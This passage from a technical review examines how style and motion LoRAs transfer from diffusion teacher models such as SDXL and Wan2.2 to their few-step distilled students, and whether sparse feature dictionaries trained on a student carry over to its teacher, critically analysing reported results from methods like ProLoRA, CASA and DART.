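$$W' = W + 0.8\,\Delta_{\text{style}} + 1.0\,\Delta_{\text{LCM}}$$

Adding the LCM update and a style LoRA to SDXL gives the same weights in either order, so speeding up a styled SDXL is equivalent to loading the style LoRA into the LCM student. This made the experiment an early test of direct transfer. The sample images have the right styles after a few steps. Luo and colleagues report no scores for the combination, so the images show that it can work but not how much of the style survives. They also scaled the style LoRA by 0.8 without explaining why.

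Two low-rank updates should interfere little if their directions are random, because two random directions in a 1280-dimensional space have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 0.03. But training doesn't choose directions at random, and both updates might favour the directions that most affect the network's output. The success of LCM-LoRA also doesn't imply that the drift in Turbo or DMD2 has low rank, since neither was trained with that constraint.

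More recently, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the performance lost when the two kinds of LoRA are combined. In *CollectionLoRA*, they trained 50 LoRAs for the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit, each of which applies one visual effect. They tested every effect on 100 AI-generated images of people or animals, with and without a public LoRA that cuts the editor's 40 guided steps to 8 network evaluations. A vision-language model judged whether each edit had worked.

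| | Effect LoRA alone | With the acceleration LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Network evaluations per image | 80 | 8 |
| Similarity to the intended style (CLIP) | 0.726 | 0.717 |
| Subject preserved, counting failed edits as zero | 4.08 | 3.90 |
| Failed edits | 14.1% | 16.8% |

The loss in these numbers is small, although Wu and colleagues call the interference between the LoRAs severe. About 700 of 5,000 edits failed without acceleration, and about 135 more failed with it. Some of this loss may not come from interference, because the acceleration LoRA could lower quality on its own. The paper's pictures do include some bad cases, with changed identities and missing detail.

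### Projecting an adapter onto the student's weights

If a student's weights have moved, we might convert the adapter to suit them. Most methods for doing this start from the singular value decomposition

$$W = U S V^\top$$

Each column of $V$ is an input pattern, the matching column of $U$ is an output pattern, and the matching singular value in $S$ is how strongly the layer maps that input to that output.

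The adapter in *LoRA-X* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) changes only a layer's singular values, so it can strengthen or weaken connections the layer already has but can't create new ones. Copying these changes directly from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a pruned and distilled version of it gave a score of 0.124 on HPSv2, which predicts human preference. Projecting the adapter onto the second model's patterns first raised the score to 0.307, about the same as for an adapter trained on that model. Evidently, the tenth pattern of one model need not correspond to the tenth pattern of another, even when the models are closely related.

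The same group extended the idea to ordinary LoRAs. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, call their method ProLoRA. It needs no training data. For each layer it first looks for a matching layer in the other model, using the subspace similarity

$$\Phi = \frac{\|U_{\text{source}}^\top U_{\text{target}}\|_F^2}{n}$$

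where $n$ is the number of patterns. The score is 1 if the two sets of patterns span the same space and 0 if they share nothing, and ProLoRA accepts pairs above 0.8. It then splits the LoRA into a part that acts on patterns the source matrix uses and a part that acts on patterns with a singular value of zero. Finally, it projects each part onto the corresponding patterns of the target.

For example, suppose both models have the weight matrix on the left, and the LoRA is the matrix on the right:

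$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.1\\0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer uses only its first input and first output. ProLoRA keeps 0.3, which connects the used input to the used output, and 0.4, which connects an unused input to an unused output. It drops 0.1 and 0.2.

If $W$ had been $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, the layer would use every pattern and ProLoRA would return the LoRA unchanged. The same is true of any square matrix without zero singular values. $\Phi$ is exactly 1 for any two such matrices, however different they are. If a student keeps the teacher's layers, ProLoRA should therefore copy the LoRA unchanged in square matrices, such as the 1280 × 1280 ones, unless it treats very small singular values as zero. In rectangular matrices, its result can differ from a copy.

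Farhadzadeh and colleagues used ProLoRA to move an origami style LoRA from SDXL to SDXL-LCM. The similarity between the two models' images, measured with DINOv2, was 0.920 with the LoRA in both models and 0.910 with it in neither. That shows little about the transfer, since the images were almost as similar without the LoRA. The change in preference score is more informative. The LoRA lowered the score by 0.015 on SDXL (from 0.259 to 0.244) and by 0.012 on SDXL-LCM (from 0.258 to 0.246), so it probably acts with similar strength in both. They don't report the result of copying the LoRA directly to SDXL-LCM, so we can't tell whether ProLoRA's projection helped.

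They did make that comparison for SSD-1B, which has fewer layers than SDXL. The table gives results for three kinds of LoRA: DreamBooth LoRAs for particular subjects, the origami LoRA, and LCM-LoRA. The style column measures the distance from images made with a LoRA trained on SSD-1B, so lower is better there.

| LoRA on SSD-1B | Subject likeness (DINOv2) | Style distance (CSD-MMD) | Preference score with LCM-LoRA |
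|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.352 | 0.239 | Not reported |
| Copied from SDXL | 0.475 | 0.166 | 0.276 |
| Moved with ProLoRA | 0.501 | 0.025 | 0.315 |
| Trained on SSD-1B | 0.539 | Reference | 0.329 |

On the same pair of models, copying did reasonably well by one measure and poorly by another. For subjects, copying gave 66 percent of the improvement that retraining gave, and projection gave 80 percent. For the origami style, copying closed only 31 percent of the distance to the retrained LoRA, while projection closed 90 percent. The last column shows that the acceleration update can also move between models, although copying it reduced quality considerably.

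ProLoRA also gives a good starting point for further training. A subject LoRA transferred from SDXL to SSD-1B reached a likeness score of 0.524 after 250 training iterations on SSD-1B, while one trained from random weights took 1,000 iterations to reach 0.539. This is useful when someone still has a few images of the subject.

### Two updates on the same pathways

Transferring a LoRA directly from a video model to its distilled student often causes visible defects. In *Exploring Data-Free LoRA Transferability for Video Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) loaded LoRAs for the open model Wan2.1 into its students and found washed-out styles and distorted bodies. To find out why, they compared the weights of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 with those of FastWan, a student that takes fewer sampling steps.

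Distillation changed each layer's singular values by at most 0.3 percent, and adding a LoRA to Wan2.1 changed them by no more than that. But a layer can change substantially while its singular values stay the same. Rotating all its outputs by 90 degrees, for example, would not change them. Wang and colleagues therefore examined the singular vectors too. Those with the largest singular values stayed almost where they were, those in the middle mixed with others of similar singular value, and those with the smallest mixed more widely.

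To describe how an update connects these patterns, they use what they call a routing matrix:

$$C = U^\top \Delta V$$

The entry $C_{ij}$ is the amount that the update $\Delta$ adds to output pattern $i$ when the layer receives input pattern $j$. We can call each such connection a pathway, and compute one routing matrix for the drift and another for the LoRA. Suppose a layer has two patterns, and the two matrices are

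$$C_{\text{drift}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_{\text{LoRA}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

In the student with the LoRA, the top-left pathway has changed by $0.5+0.5=1.0$, twice the change from either training run alone. Wang and colleagues call this an overload. In the bottom-right pathway, the two updates cancel, so the net change is $0.5-0.5=0$.

Despite the cancellation, the LoRA lowers the bottom-right pathway by 0.5 relative to the student alone, the same amount as in the teacher, as the calculation for a linear layer requires. The sum is zero because the LoRA reverses the change that distillation made. Cancellation can therefore harm the student's ability to work in a few steps at least as much as it can harm the LoRA's style.

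Wang and colleagues found that the distillation update and the LoRA updates overlap. They grouped patterns that mix with each other into clusters. The distillation update was concentrated in a few clusters, mostly those with the largest singular values, while the LoRA updates were spread more evenly. The overlap was therefore strongest in a few clusters that the student relies on heavily. In some of these clusters the updates pointed the same way, and in others they opposed each other.

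To test whether overloading these pathways does damage, they added random noise to the 5 percent of cluster pairs where FastWan's drift was strongest. The videos then had duplicated characters and extra limbs, much like the failures with LoRAs. They call this direct causal evidence. The test shows that disturbing these pathways can cause such failures, but they report no run with the same noise on other pathways, so it doesn't show that these are especially fragile. Random noise also disturbs the model rather differently from a LoRA.

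Their remedy is a method called CASA, for Cluster-Aware Spectral Arbitration. It rewrites the LoRA with two main rules:

- Where the drift is weak, CASA subtracts it from the LoRA. In the example, the bottom-right entry becomes $-0.5-0.5=-1.0$. Added to the drift of 0.5, this leaves $-0.5$, which is what the LoRA produces in the teacher.
- Where the drift is strong and the updates reinforce each other too much, CASA keeps only the larger of the two. In the example, the top-left total falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

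It leaves the LoRA unchanged on the remaining pathways. Once a pair of models has been analyzed, converting a LoRA takes about five seconds for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and a minute for the 14-billion-parameter one.

The experiments compared CASA with direct transfer on eight combinations of LoRA and student, four with students that take fewer steps and four with students that generate frames in order so that video can stream. CSD measures how similar the student's videos are in artistic style to the teacher's videos made with the same LoRA. The quality score comes from VideoAlign, a model that rates how videos look and move.

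| LoRA and student | Quality, direct | Quality, CASA | Style match, direct | Style match, CASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Willie, FastWan 1.3B | 1.27 | 1.58 | 78.4 | 81.5 |
| Steamboat Willie, Rolling Forcing | 2.31 | 2.45 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| Jinx, FastWan 1.3B | 1.46 | 1.51 | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| Jinx, Rolling Forcing | 2.69 | 2.67 | 71.3 | 73.8 |
| Film Noir, FastWan 14B | 1.90 | 2.03 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
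| Film Noir, Krea Realtime | 2.92 | 2.95 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| Steamboat Willie, FastWan 14B | 1.86 | 1.95 | 63.5 | 62.6 |
| Steamboat Willie, Krea Realtime | 2.04 | 2.00 | 70.1 | 72.3 |

CASA modestly improved the style match in seven of the eight cases, by an average of 1.5 points over all eight, and quality in six. Direct transfer must also have kept some of the style, because on FastWan 1.3B it matched the teacher's style much better than ProLoRA, which scored 60.2 for Steamboat Willie and 52.3 for Jinx. Wang and colleagues don't report the score of a student without a LoRA, so we can't tell from the table how much of the style the LoRA contributed.

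When tested separately on FastWan 1.3B, the two rules improved different measures. With Steamboat Willie, subtracting the drift raised the style match from 78.4 to 81.0, and limiting the overload raised quality from 1.27 to 1.60. Each rule slightly lowered the measure that the other improved.

The LoRA may be responsible for less of the gain in style than it seems. Subtracting the drift turns part of the student back into the teacher, and the style match compares the student's videos with the teacher's, so it could rise even if the LoRA worked no better than before. Subtracting the same drift from a student without a LoRA could test this by showing whether its videos also become more like the teacher's. Wang and colleagues removed weak drift from two students in a separate experiment, but they measured only quality. Removing it from the weaker half of the clusters lowered Rolling Forcing's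 image quality from 67.6 to 65.9, so much of that drift was not essential to image quality.

### Similar weights, different effects

Overlap between the weight updates would be a more convincing explanation if it could predict which LoRAs fail. Li and colleagues examined this with Wan2.2, a newer model that turns a still image and a prompt into a video. The teacher takes 40 steps and the student takes four. They collected eight public LoRAs for camera movements, actions and animation styles, and used each to make 88 videos, one for every pairing of eight prompts with eleven starting images.

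They measure functional recovery with four averages of a score $s$:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\bar s(\text{student with LoRA})-\bar s(\text{student without})}{\bar s(\text{teacher with LoRA})-\bar s(\text{teacher without})}$$

If a LoRA raises the score from 0.50 to 0.60 in the teacher and from 0.52 to 0.55 in the student, the recovery is 0.3. If the student's score falls to 0.45 instead, the recovery is −0.7. The score was CSD for one animation style, and for the other LoRAs it came from VideoMAE, a network that recognises what happens in videos. Li and colleagues chose the score for each LoRA from the teacher's videos alone. They dropped two LoRAs that had almost no measurable effect on the teacher, because dividing by a number near zero gives meaningless ratios.

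The table gives the recovery for the other six with direct transfer, CASA and DART (the method Li and colleagues propose). The size of each LoRA is its Frobenius norm, measured on ten layers.

| LoRA | Size | Direct | CASA | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic 2D animation | 52.3 | −1.27 | −4.02 | −0.02 |
| Flying | 0.12 | −0.54 | −0.69 | −0.26 |
| Camera circles the subject | 2.16 | −0.85 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
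| Anime style | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Drone shot | 2.07 | −0.77 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| Subject turns around | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Mean | | −0.46 | −0.61 | 0.13 |

With direct transfer, four of the six LoRAs moved the score in the wrong direction, yet the six were nearly identical by the geometric measures that Li and colleagues used. One measure, which compares how a LoRA lies relative to the teacher's patterns and to those of the partly distilled model, ranged only from 0.00264 to 0.00265. They conclude that this kind of compatibility between weights can't predict which LoRAs will work.

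That conclusion is right for those measures, but the size of the adapter, a simpler property of the weights, tracks recovery much better. The comparison of patterns divides by the size of the LoRA, so it leaves out size differences, even though one adapter is more than 500 times as large as another. Larger adapters recover worse under direct transfer, with only the flying and anime LoRAs out of order. An ordering this good would occur by chance in 6 of 720 cases. There are only six adapters, and nobody predicted the pattern beforehand, but it fits the first-order argument, which works best for small adapters.

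Li and colleagues also tried reducing the strength of all the LoRAs. At 75 percent strength, mean recovery was 0.12, compared with −0.46 at full strength. That is almost as good as DART and only requires changing one number. Recovery didn't rise steadily as strength fell, though. It was 0.00 at half strength and 0.07 at a quarter. Joint video quality, an average over several measures of appearance and faithfulness to the starting image, was 0.901 at 75 percent strength, 0.923 with DART and 0.924 for the student without a LoRA.

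Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of the first-order argument, though it was small. They gave the teacher and the student fixed inputs and measured how the LoRA changed each model's prediction. Wan2.2 has separate branches for high and low noise. The two changes had an average cosine of 0.45 in nine comparisons where both models used the same branch, and 0.07 in three where the branches differed. The changes were about the same size in both models but had considerably different directions, so distillation did change the local response for this pair of models. Li and colleagues rightly don't claim that the shorter schedule caused this.

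DART uses measurements of this kind to correct the adapter. It first rotates the LoRA to fit patterns closer to the student's. It then splits the result into 32 parts, each of rank one, and runs a close approximation of the student with a little of each part added or subtracted. Finally, it chooses a multiplier for every part by minimising

$$\|Ba-b\|^2+\lambda\|a-\mathbf{1}\|^2$$

The vector $a$ holds the multipliers, $Ba$ describes the response predicted from the measurements, and $b$ describes the desired response. The desired response has the same direction as the LoRA's response in the teacher and is spread evenly over the student's steps. The second term keeps each multiplier near 1 unless the measurements support changing it. A conversion takes nearly four hours, including 96 minutes of preparation that can be reused for other LoRAs for the same two models.

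Both stages matter for some adapters. For the LoRA that makes the camera circle the subject, recovery was −0.81 with adjusted multipliers alone, 0.49 with rotation alone, and 0.54 with both.

DART has the only positive mean recovery, but its advantage over CASA looks much smaller in the results for individual adapters. CASA improved on direct transfer for four of the six LoRAs and beat DART on two. CASA's mean is low because of a single score of −4.02, for the elastic animation style. The median recovery is 0.13 for both methods.

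DART also succeeded partly by switching adapters off. For elastic animation, flying and the drone shot, all 32 multipliers were close to zero, which avoids damage but doesn't restore the effect. Most of the average improvement in quality over direct transfer came from switching off the elastic animation LoRA. Excluding that LoRA, the average change was −0.0006.

These adapters also give a rough estimate of the measurement error. Their multipliers are all near zero, so the student should produce almost the same videos with the LoRA as without it, and the recovery should be about 0. It was −0.26 for flying and −0.25 for the drone shot. Unless the multipliers fail to describe the whole converted adapter, individual recoveries can be off by about 0.25, and a mean of 0.13 over six of them isn't clearly different from zero.

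Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other students. On a distilled HunyuanVideo 1.5, mean recovery was −0.44 for direct transfer, −0.24 for CASA and 0.08 for DART. On CausalWan2.2, it was −0.42, −0.18 and 0.13, respectively. CASA did better than direct transfer on both students, which supports the view that one adapter caused its poor mean in the first comparison.

### Why image sliders seem to transfer better than video LoRAs

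SDXL's sliders kept most of their effect on all four of its students, whereas the LoRAs for Wan2.2 mostly had the wrong effect. The formulas probably don't explain the difference. Both experiments compare each model with its own output without the adapter, and both recoveries are the student's change divided by the teacher's. Li and colleagues report this ratio themselves, while the SDXL recoveries given earlier were calculated from the percentage changes that Gandikota and Bau report for each model. The scores, however, are very different. A CLIP score is based on a single picture, whereas a score for camera movement depends on 129 frames, and a student with jerky or broken motion could lose points for reasons unrelated to the LoRA. The size of the effect on the teacher matters too. SDXL's adapters had large effects on SDXL itself, so small errors hardly change the ratio, but a recovery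 of −4.02 could come from a small effect on the teacher as easily as from great damage to the student. Nobody seems to have applied both kinds of score to the same adapter.

The kind of adapter is a weaker explanation. Li and colleagues tested styles and movements on the same two models, and both groups had good and bad results. Among the styles, anime had a recovery of 0.30 and elastic animation −1.27. Among the movements, the turning subject had 0.34 and the circling camera −0.85. Concept Sliders could still be easier to transfer than the LoRAs shared online, perhaps because their training changes the model only slightly, along one attribute. The ordering by size makes this worth checking, and it would take little work to measure the norms of SDXL's sliders and test them at increasing strength until they fail.

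The number of steps can't easily explain the contrast, because SDXL's students cut the steps at least as sharply as Wan2.2's student. Step count might matter more for video, where the early steps have to determine movement as well as layout, but this is untested. One test would be to run the LoRA on the 40-step teacher with only four steps, and on one student with different numbers of steps. Cutting steps may not be the only cause of trouble, since Wang and colleagues found similar overlap between updates in a version of HunyuanVideo 1.5 distilled to work without a second guidance pass, and CASA raised that model's style match from 75.8 to 77.5.

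The effect of model size is also hard to isolate. CASA helped less on the 14-billion-parameter students than on the smaller ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models tolerate conflicting updates better. But the LoRAs and students differed between the two sizes, and direct transfer did very badly on the Wan2.2 student, which is one of the larger ones.

The remaining explanation is a conflict between weight updates, which researchers have examined most closely, but only in video models. They haven't compared those results with a case where transfer works. If the routing matrices for SDXL's sliders and for the drift in Turbo or DMD2 show little overlap on strong pathways, the explanation would be much stronger. If they overlap as much as those in FastWan, overlap can't explain why a LoRA fails.

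## Reading one model's activations with a dictionary trained on the other

A dictionary makes a model's activations easier to inspect than an adapter does, because the dictionary's encoder lists the features active at each position of the image. If one dictionary fits both models, a researcher can check whether a feature such as glasses or tiger stripes is active on the same content in each. Surkov et al. and Xu et al. both trained dictionaries on a student and then used them on its teacher. Using a teacher's dictionary on its student remains untested.

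### The dictionaries for SDXL-Turbo

To decide where to train, Surkov and colleagues switched off each of Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks in turn and looked at how the images changed. The blocks with the largest effects were down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. Each block computes an update $u$ and adds it to the activation it receives:

$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + u$$

Each block has its own dictionary, which decomposes $u$ rather than $h_{\text{out}}$, so its features describe only what that block adds to the output of earlier blocks. The dictionary processes each grid position separately.

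The training activations came from generating images for 1.5 million captions in one step, which starts from pure noise, so they included none from partly denoised latents. The largest dictionaries have 5,120 features, of which between 5 and 160 are active at any position. Features can go dead during training, meaning they stop activating and no longer describe anything. An extra loss term trained inactive features to reduce the remaining error, and none were dead at the end.

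The table gives the explained variance of the 5,120-feature dictionaries on one-step Turbo. For the last column, Surkov and colleagues replaced a block's update with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how different the image looked with LPIPS, a score that is 0 for identical images.

| Block | 5 active | 10 active | 20 active | Change in the image, 20 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 67.8% | 73.7% | 78.8% | 0.219 |
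| mid.0 | 50.8% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 0.133 |
| up.0.0 | 57.2% | 64.2% | 70.6% | 0.130 |
| up.0.1 | 59.5% | 67.1% | 74.2% | 0.110 |

The dictionary for down.2.1 reconstructs its block best, yet using its reconstruction changes the image most. This block mainly controls composition, so a small error there may move or resize an object, while a similar error in up.0.1 would mostly alter texture. Explained variance doesn't measure how much the reconstruction error affects the image.

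The features have recognisable meanings in Turbo. Images that strongly activate the same feature have an average CLIP similarity of 0.70 to 0.76, depending on the block, compared with 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images made from the same prompt. For single neurons, the average is only 0.65 to 0.67. For the down.2.1 block, Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o write a caption for each feature, such as "Indoor plants and greenery", and ran Turbo on the 100 prompts closest to that caption. On average, the feature was active in at least one position in 60 percent of the images, compared with 6 percent for random prompts.

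### From one step of Turbo to twenty steps of SDXL

The first version of the paper, *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, came out in October 2024, and Surkov and colleagues published an updated version at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their project page, EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, presents generalisation to multi-step generation as a new result of the update.

For this test, they generated 100 images with four-step Turbo and with 20-step SDXL. They applied the dictionaries with 160 active features unchanged and computed explained variance at every step. They plot the results as curves and describe explained variance as remaining high throughout for both models.

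This result is better than we would expect from the training data. Late in generation, SDXL receives a latent with hardly any noise, whereas the dictionaries learned only from runs on pure noise. A dictionary that mostly described how Turbo responds to noise should have failed there, so the features probably describe image content, which the two models share, more than the noise level.

At the models' usual image sizes, the four blocks have 16 × 16 positions in Turbo and 32 × 32 in SDXL, so 100 images give 25,600 activation vectors per step for Turbo and 102,400 for SDXL. The dictionary works on either grid because it processes one position at a time. Each position corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in both models, but that patch covers a quarter as much of the picture in SDXL. A face that fills 16 positions in Turbo fills 64 in SDXL, and a patch that holds a whole eye in Turbo may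 hold only part of one in SDXL. Any count of how often a feature is active has to account for the difference in grid size, for example by using the fraction of the image the feature covers. SDXL's extra positions don't make the sample more varied, since they come from the same number of images.

Surkov and colleagues then checked whether the same features stay active from one step to the next. At each step they computed the cosine similarity between the strengths of all 5,120 features and their strengths at the previous step. With only three features, for example, strengths of $(3,4,0)$ at one step and $(3,0,4)$ at the next would give a cosine of $9/25=0.36$, because only the first feature is active at both steps. In their runs, the similarity rose quickly and stayed high for most of the process.

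Features can change a lot over a whole run even when neighbouring steps overlap heavily. A cosine of 0.98 is an angle of about 11 degrees, and eight such turns in the same direction would leave the first and last lists of features with nothing in common. Neighbouring steps of a 20-step run also receive similar latents, so some overlap is inevitable. Comparing the first step with every later one would show how much the features change in total. The measure also compares each model only with itself, so SDXL's features could be stable and still differ from Turbo's.

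### What high explained variance leaves open

A dictionary can reconstruct an activation from the wrong features, especially when it has 5,120 vectors for a space of 1,280 dimensions and 160 of them are active. By a rough calculation, even 5,120 random vectors could account for about 40 percent of a random activation's squared length with 160 active and the best possible strengths, and about 7 percent with ten active. Real activations aren't random, but these estimates show why the version with ten active features would be a stricter test of transfer, and why a random dictionary would be a useful control.

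The score also needs to be compared with that of a dictionary trained on SDXL itself. If Turbo's dictionary explained 80 percent of the variance in SDXL, transfer would lose almost nothing if SDXL's own dictionary explained 82 percent, but Turbo's features would leave out a substantial part of what SDXL computes if it explained 95 percent. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in a diffusion language model. On the instruction-tuned model, dictionaries trained before tuning behaved almost identically to dictionaries trained on the tuned model itself, except at the deepest of six layers.

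A researcher could train such a dictionary for SDXL by adding noise to captioned photographs and running the model once on each. This would take much less computing than generating 1.5 million images in many steps. At 1,024 positions per photograph, 375,000 photographs would supply 384 million activation vectors per block, the same number used to train Turbo's dictionaries. The noise levels should cover the whole schedule, since SDXL works at all of them.

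Good reconstruction also doesn't establish that a feature is active on the same content in both models. Turbo's tiger-texture feature might help reconstruct zebras in SDXL, which would raise explained variance even though the feature's meaning had changed. The caption test that Surkov and colleagues ran on Turbo would help settle this. If the feature captioned "Indoor plants and greenery" is active in 60 percent of Turbo's images for the matching prompts, we can check whether the figure is similar for the same prompts on SDXL, with random prompts as a control. A stricter test would give both models the same noisy latent at the same resolution and correlate the feature's strength position by position.

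Rare features can disappear without visibly changing explained variance. If 160 features are active at every position, and all features contribute equally when active and don't overlap, a feature active at one position in 10,000 accounts for less than a millionth of the total variance. A small sample can also miss rare features. If a feature occurs in one image in 1,000, there is a 90 percent chance that none of 100 images contains it. To find a rare feature, such as one for a particular kind of disturbing content, researchers need prompts chosen to activate it.

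Surkov and colleagues tested numerically whether features can edit images, but they ran the test on four-step Turbo, so it doesn't fill these gaps for SDXL. For SDXL, they show examples of interventions.

### Why transfer can succeed in only one direction

Suppose each model's activations consist of up to three independent features with vectors at right angles, and the features vary by these amounts:

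| Feature | Variance in the student | Variance in the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 60 | 60 |
| Colour | 30 | 40 |
| Sharp detail | 10 | 0 |

A dictionary trained on the student has entries for layout, colour and sharp detail. It explains 100 percent of the variance in the teacher, where the entry for sharp detail stays at zero. A dictionary trained on the teacher has entries only for layout and colour, because sharp detail is absent from the teacher's activations. It misses sharp detail in the student completely but still explains 90 percent of the student's variance, which may look like a success.

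Something like this could happen at the highest noise level, where a one-step student has to compute the details of a finished picture while the teacher predicts only a blur. The teacher's features might then be a subset of the student's. If so, a dictionary trained on Turbo would fit SDXL well, even if SDXL's dictionary fit Turbo poorly.

The student's features could also be a subset of SDXL's. SDXL may have features that it uses only in late steps, to repair small faults in an almost finished image. A one-step student has no late steps, so it might lose these features or use them differently. The high explained variance throughout SDXL's run limits how much variation such features can account for, but some could still exist and matter.

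The dictionary's limited size is another source of asymmetry. A dictionary trained on all of SDXL's noise levels must divide its 5,120 entries among them, while one trained on one-step Turbo can use every entry for a single noise level. SDXL's dictionary might therefore do worse on Turbo even if the teacher had every feature the student has. Training a second SDXL dictionary only at the highest noise level would separate the effect of limited size from a real difference between the models.

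The available results are most useful for studying a fast student and applying the findings to its teacher. They give much less support for training a dictionary on SDXL and using it to check Turbo for unwanted features, because that dictionary would have no separate entry for a feature that distillation created.

### Student dictionaries on SANA

Xu and colleagues provide the best data on editing a teacher's images with a student's dictionary. They trained 150 dictionaries of 18,432 features each on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They then reused the 15 dictionaries from a middle layer of SANA-Sprint on its many-step teacher, SANA.

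Their benchmark has 1,000 cases, such as changing a dress to red. To choose a feature for "red dress", they collected the patches of the student's images that activate each feature most strongly, then used an image-and-text network, SigLIP 2, to find the feature whose patches best match the difference between "red dress" and "dress". At every step, they added this one feature's vector to the activations in the part of the image showing the dress. For comparison, they also tried adding the full difference between the activations for the original prompt and those for a prompt that asks for a red dress. This comparison method has an advantage because it uses activations from an image that already has the desired change.

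The table shows the averages. The gain is the increase in the SigLIP 2 match score between the edited region and the requested description, and the outside change is the LPIPS difference in the rest of the picture. Each case uses the strength that gave the largest gain.

| | SANA-Sprint (student) | SANA (teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one feature, mean of 15 dictionaries | 0.0306 | 0.0284 |
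| Gain from the full activation difference | 0.0388 | 0.0348 |
| First gain as a share of the second | 79% | 82% |
| Outside change from one feature, mean of 15 dictionaries | 0.160 | 0.239 |
| Outside change from the full activation difference | 0.147 | 0.219 |

The student's features achieve about the same share of the possible gain in both models, with the best dictionary reaching 86 percent in each. Their side effects are 49 percent larger in the teacher. The full activation difference, which comes from the teacher's own activations, also has side effects 49 percent larger than in the student. The increase is therefore probably due more to how the teacher responds to interventions than to the use of the student's dictionary.

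The choice of feature matters about equally in both models. When Xu and colleagues matched the patches to "red dress" without subtracting "dress", they often got a feature for dresses in general. With the subtraction, the average gain was 40 percent higher in the student and 44 percent higher in the teacher, so the effect does not depend only on the size of the push. Dictionaries that edit the student well also tend to edit the teacher well. Across the 15 dictionaries, the correlation between the gains in the two models is 0.95, or 0.78 without the two weakest.

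Because the patches came from the student's images, these results connect a feature's meaning in the student with its effect in the teacher. They don't show that the feature is active on red dresses in the teacher when nobody intervenes. Xu and colleagues did not train a dictionary on SANA, so we don't know whether one trained on the teacher would do better.

The dictionaries for the students give another reason to be careful with explained variance, which can be high even when few features are in use. One dictionary for an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt has an explained variance of 0.9997, but only 1.5 percent of its features were in use near the end of training. On SANA-Sprint, one type of dictionary explained 0.996 of the variance in layer 2 with 35 percent of its features in use, but only 0.854 in layer 26 with all of them in use.

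The formula may be partly responsible for such high values. Xu and colleagues pool all the entries of all the activation vectors before computing the variance, so a constant difference between entries counts as variation. Suppose activations have two entries, one always near 100 and the other near 0, and each varies with a variance of 1. The pooled variance is $50^2+1=2501$. A dictionary that reproduced only the two averages would leave a variance of 1 and score

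$$1-\frac{1}{2501}=0.9996$$

without distinguishing any image from any other. A test of transfer should therefore subtract each entry's average first, or at least report how well the averages alone would do.

### Adapting the dictionary to the other model

If a dictionary fits the second model imperfectly, a researcher can keep its encoder and retrain only its decoder. The encoder determines when each feature is active, so each feature keeps its identity while the decoder learns a new vector for it. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, used this approach to adapt dictionaries to a new kind of harmful content within the same model. They first trained the dictionaries on the difference between activations for a safe prompt and for a harmful counterpart, in six categories such as violence and self-harm. They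 then froze the encoder and retrained the decoder on a small amount of data about sexual content.

For prompts in the sexual category, the share of images that a detector flagged as unsafe fell from 16.5 to 8.0 percent in FLUX.1-dev and from 29.6 to 16.2 percent in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. These results are for the whole method, which also selects the layer and the type of intervention, so retraining the decoder may account for only part of the improvement. Xue and colleagues didn't move dictionaries between a teacher and a student, but the same procedure would apply to that case.

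For SDXL, it would mean running Turbo's encoder on SDXL's activations $h$ to get the feature strengths $s(h)$, and then choosing a new decoder $W$ and offset $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_h \big\|h - W s(h) - b\big\|^2$$

Suppose the smile direction turns by 30 degrees, as in the earlier example, and nothing else varies. Turbo represents a smile of strength $a$ as $(a,0)$, and SDXL represents it as $(0.87a,\,0.5a)$. Turbo's encoder uses only the first entry, so it measures the smile in SDXL as $0.87a$. The retrained decoder learns the vector $(1,\,0.58)$, and multiplying it by $0.87a$ gives $(0.87a,\,0.5a)$, a perfect reconstruction. The new vector points along SDXL's smile direction, so it should also be a better one to add when editing.

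Retraining the decoder has limits. If the smile direction turned by 90 degrees, the encoder would measure zero for every smile, and no decoder could recover it. If the direction for a second quantity, such as contrast, turned along with it, the encoder would mix some contrast into its measurement of smiling. And if SDXL had a feature that Turbo lacked, retraining the decoder wouldn't add a dictionary entry for it.

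The retrained vectors could also help measure what distillation changed. A cosine near 1 between a feature's old and new vectors would suggest that the feature kept its direction, while features with lower values would need closer examination. Retraining might change some vectors even when the model is the same, so the procedure should first be run on fresh activations from Turbo.

A crosscoder learns one set of features for several sets of activations at once. Surkov and colleagues mention crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024, as a way to study connections between the parts of larger diffusion models and between their steps. Applied to a teacher and a student, a crosscoder could compute shared strengths from both models' activations for the same input and give every feature two vectors, one per model:

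$$s=\sigma\big(E_T h_T + E_S h_S + c\big),\qquad \hat h_T = D_T s + b_T,\qquad \hat h_S = D_S s + b_S$$

Here $T$ is the teacher, $S$ is the student, $E$ and $D$ are the encoder and decoder matrices, and $b$ and $c$ are offsets. In the example with layout, colour and sharp detail, the crosscoder would learn all three features. The vector for sharp detail would have a length near zero in the teacher and a normal length in the student, so a single dictionary would show the asymmetry. If the direction for a smile had turned by 30 degrees between the teacher and the student, its two vectors would have a cosine of 0.87.

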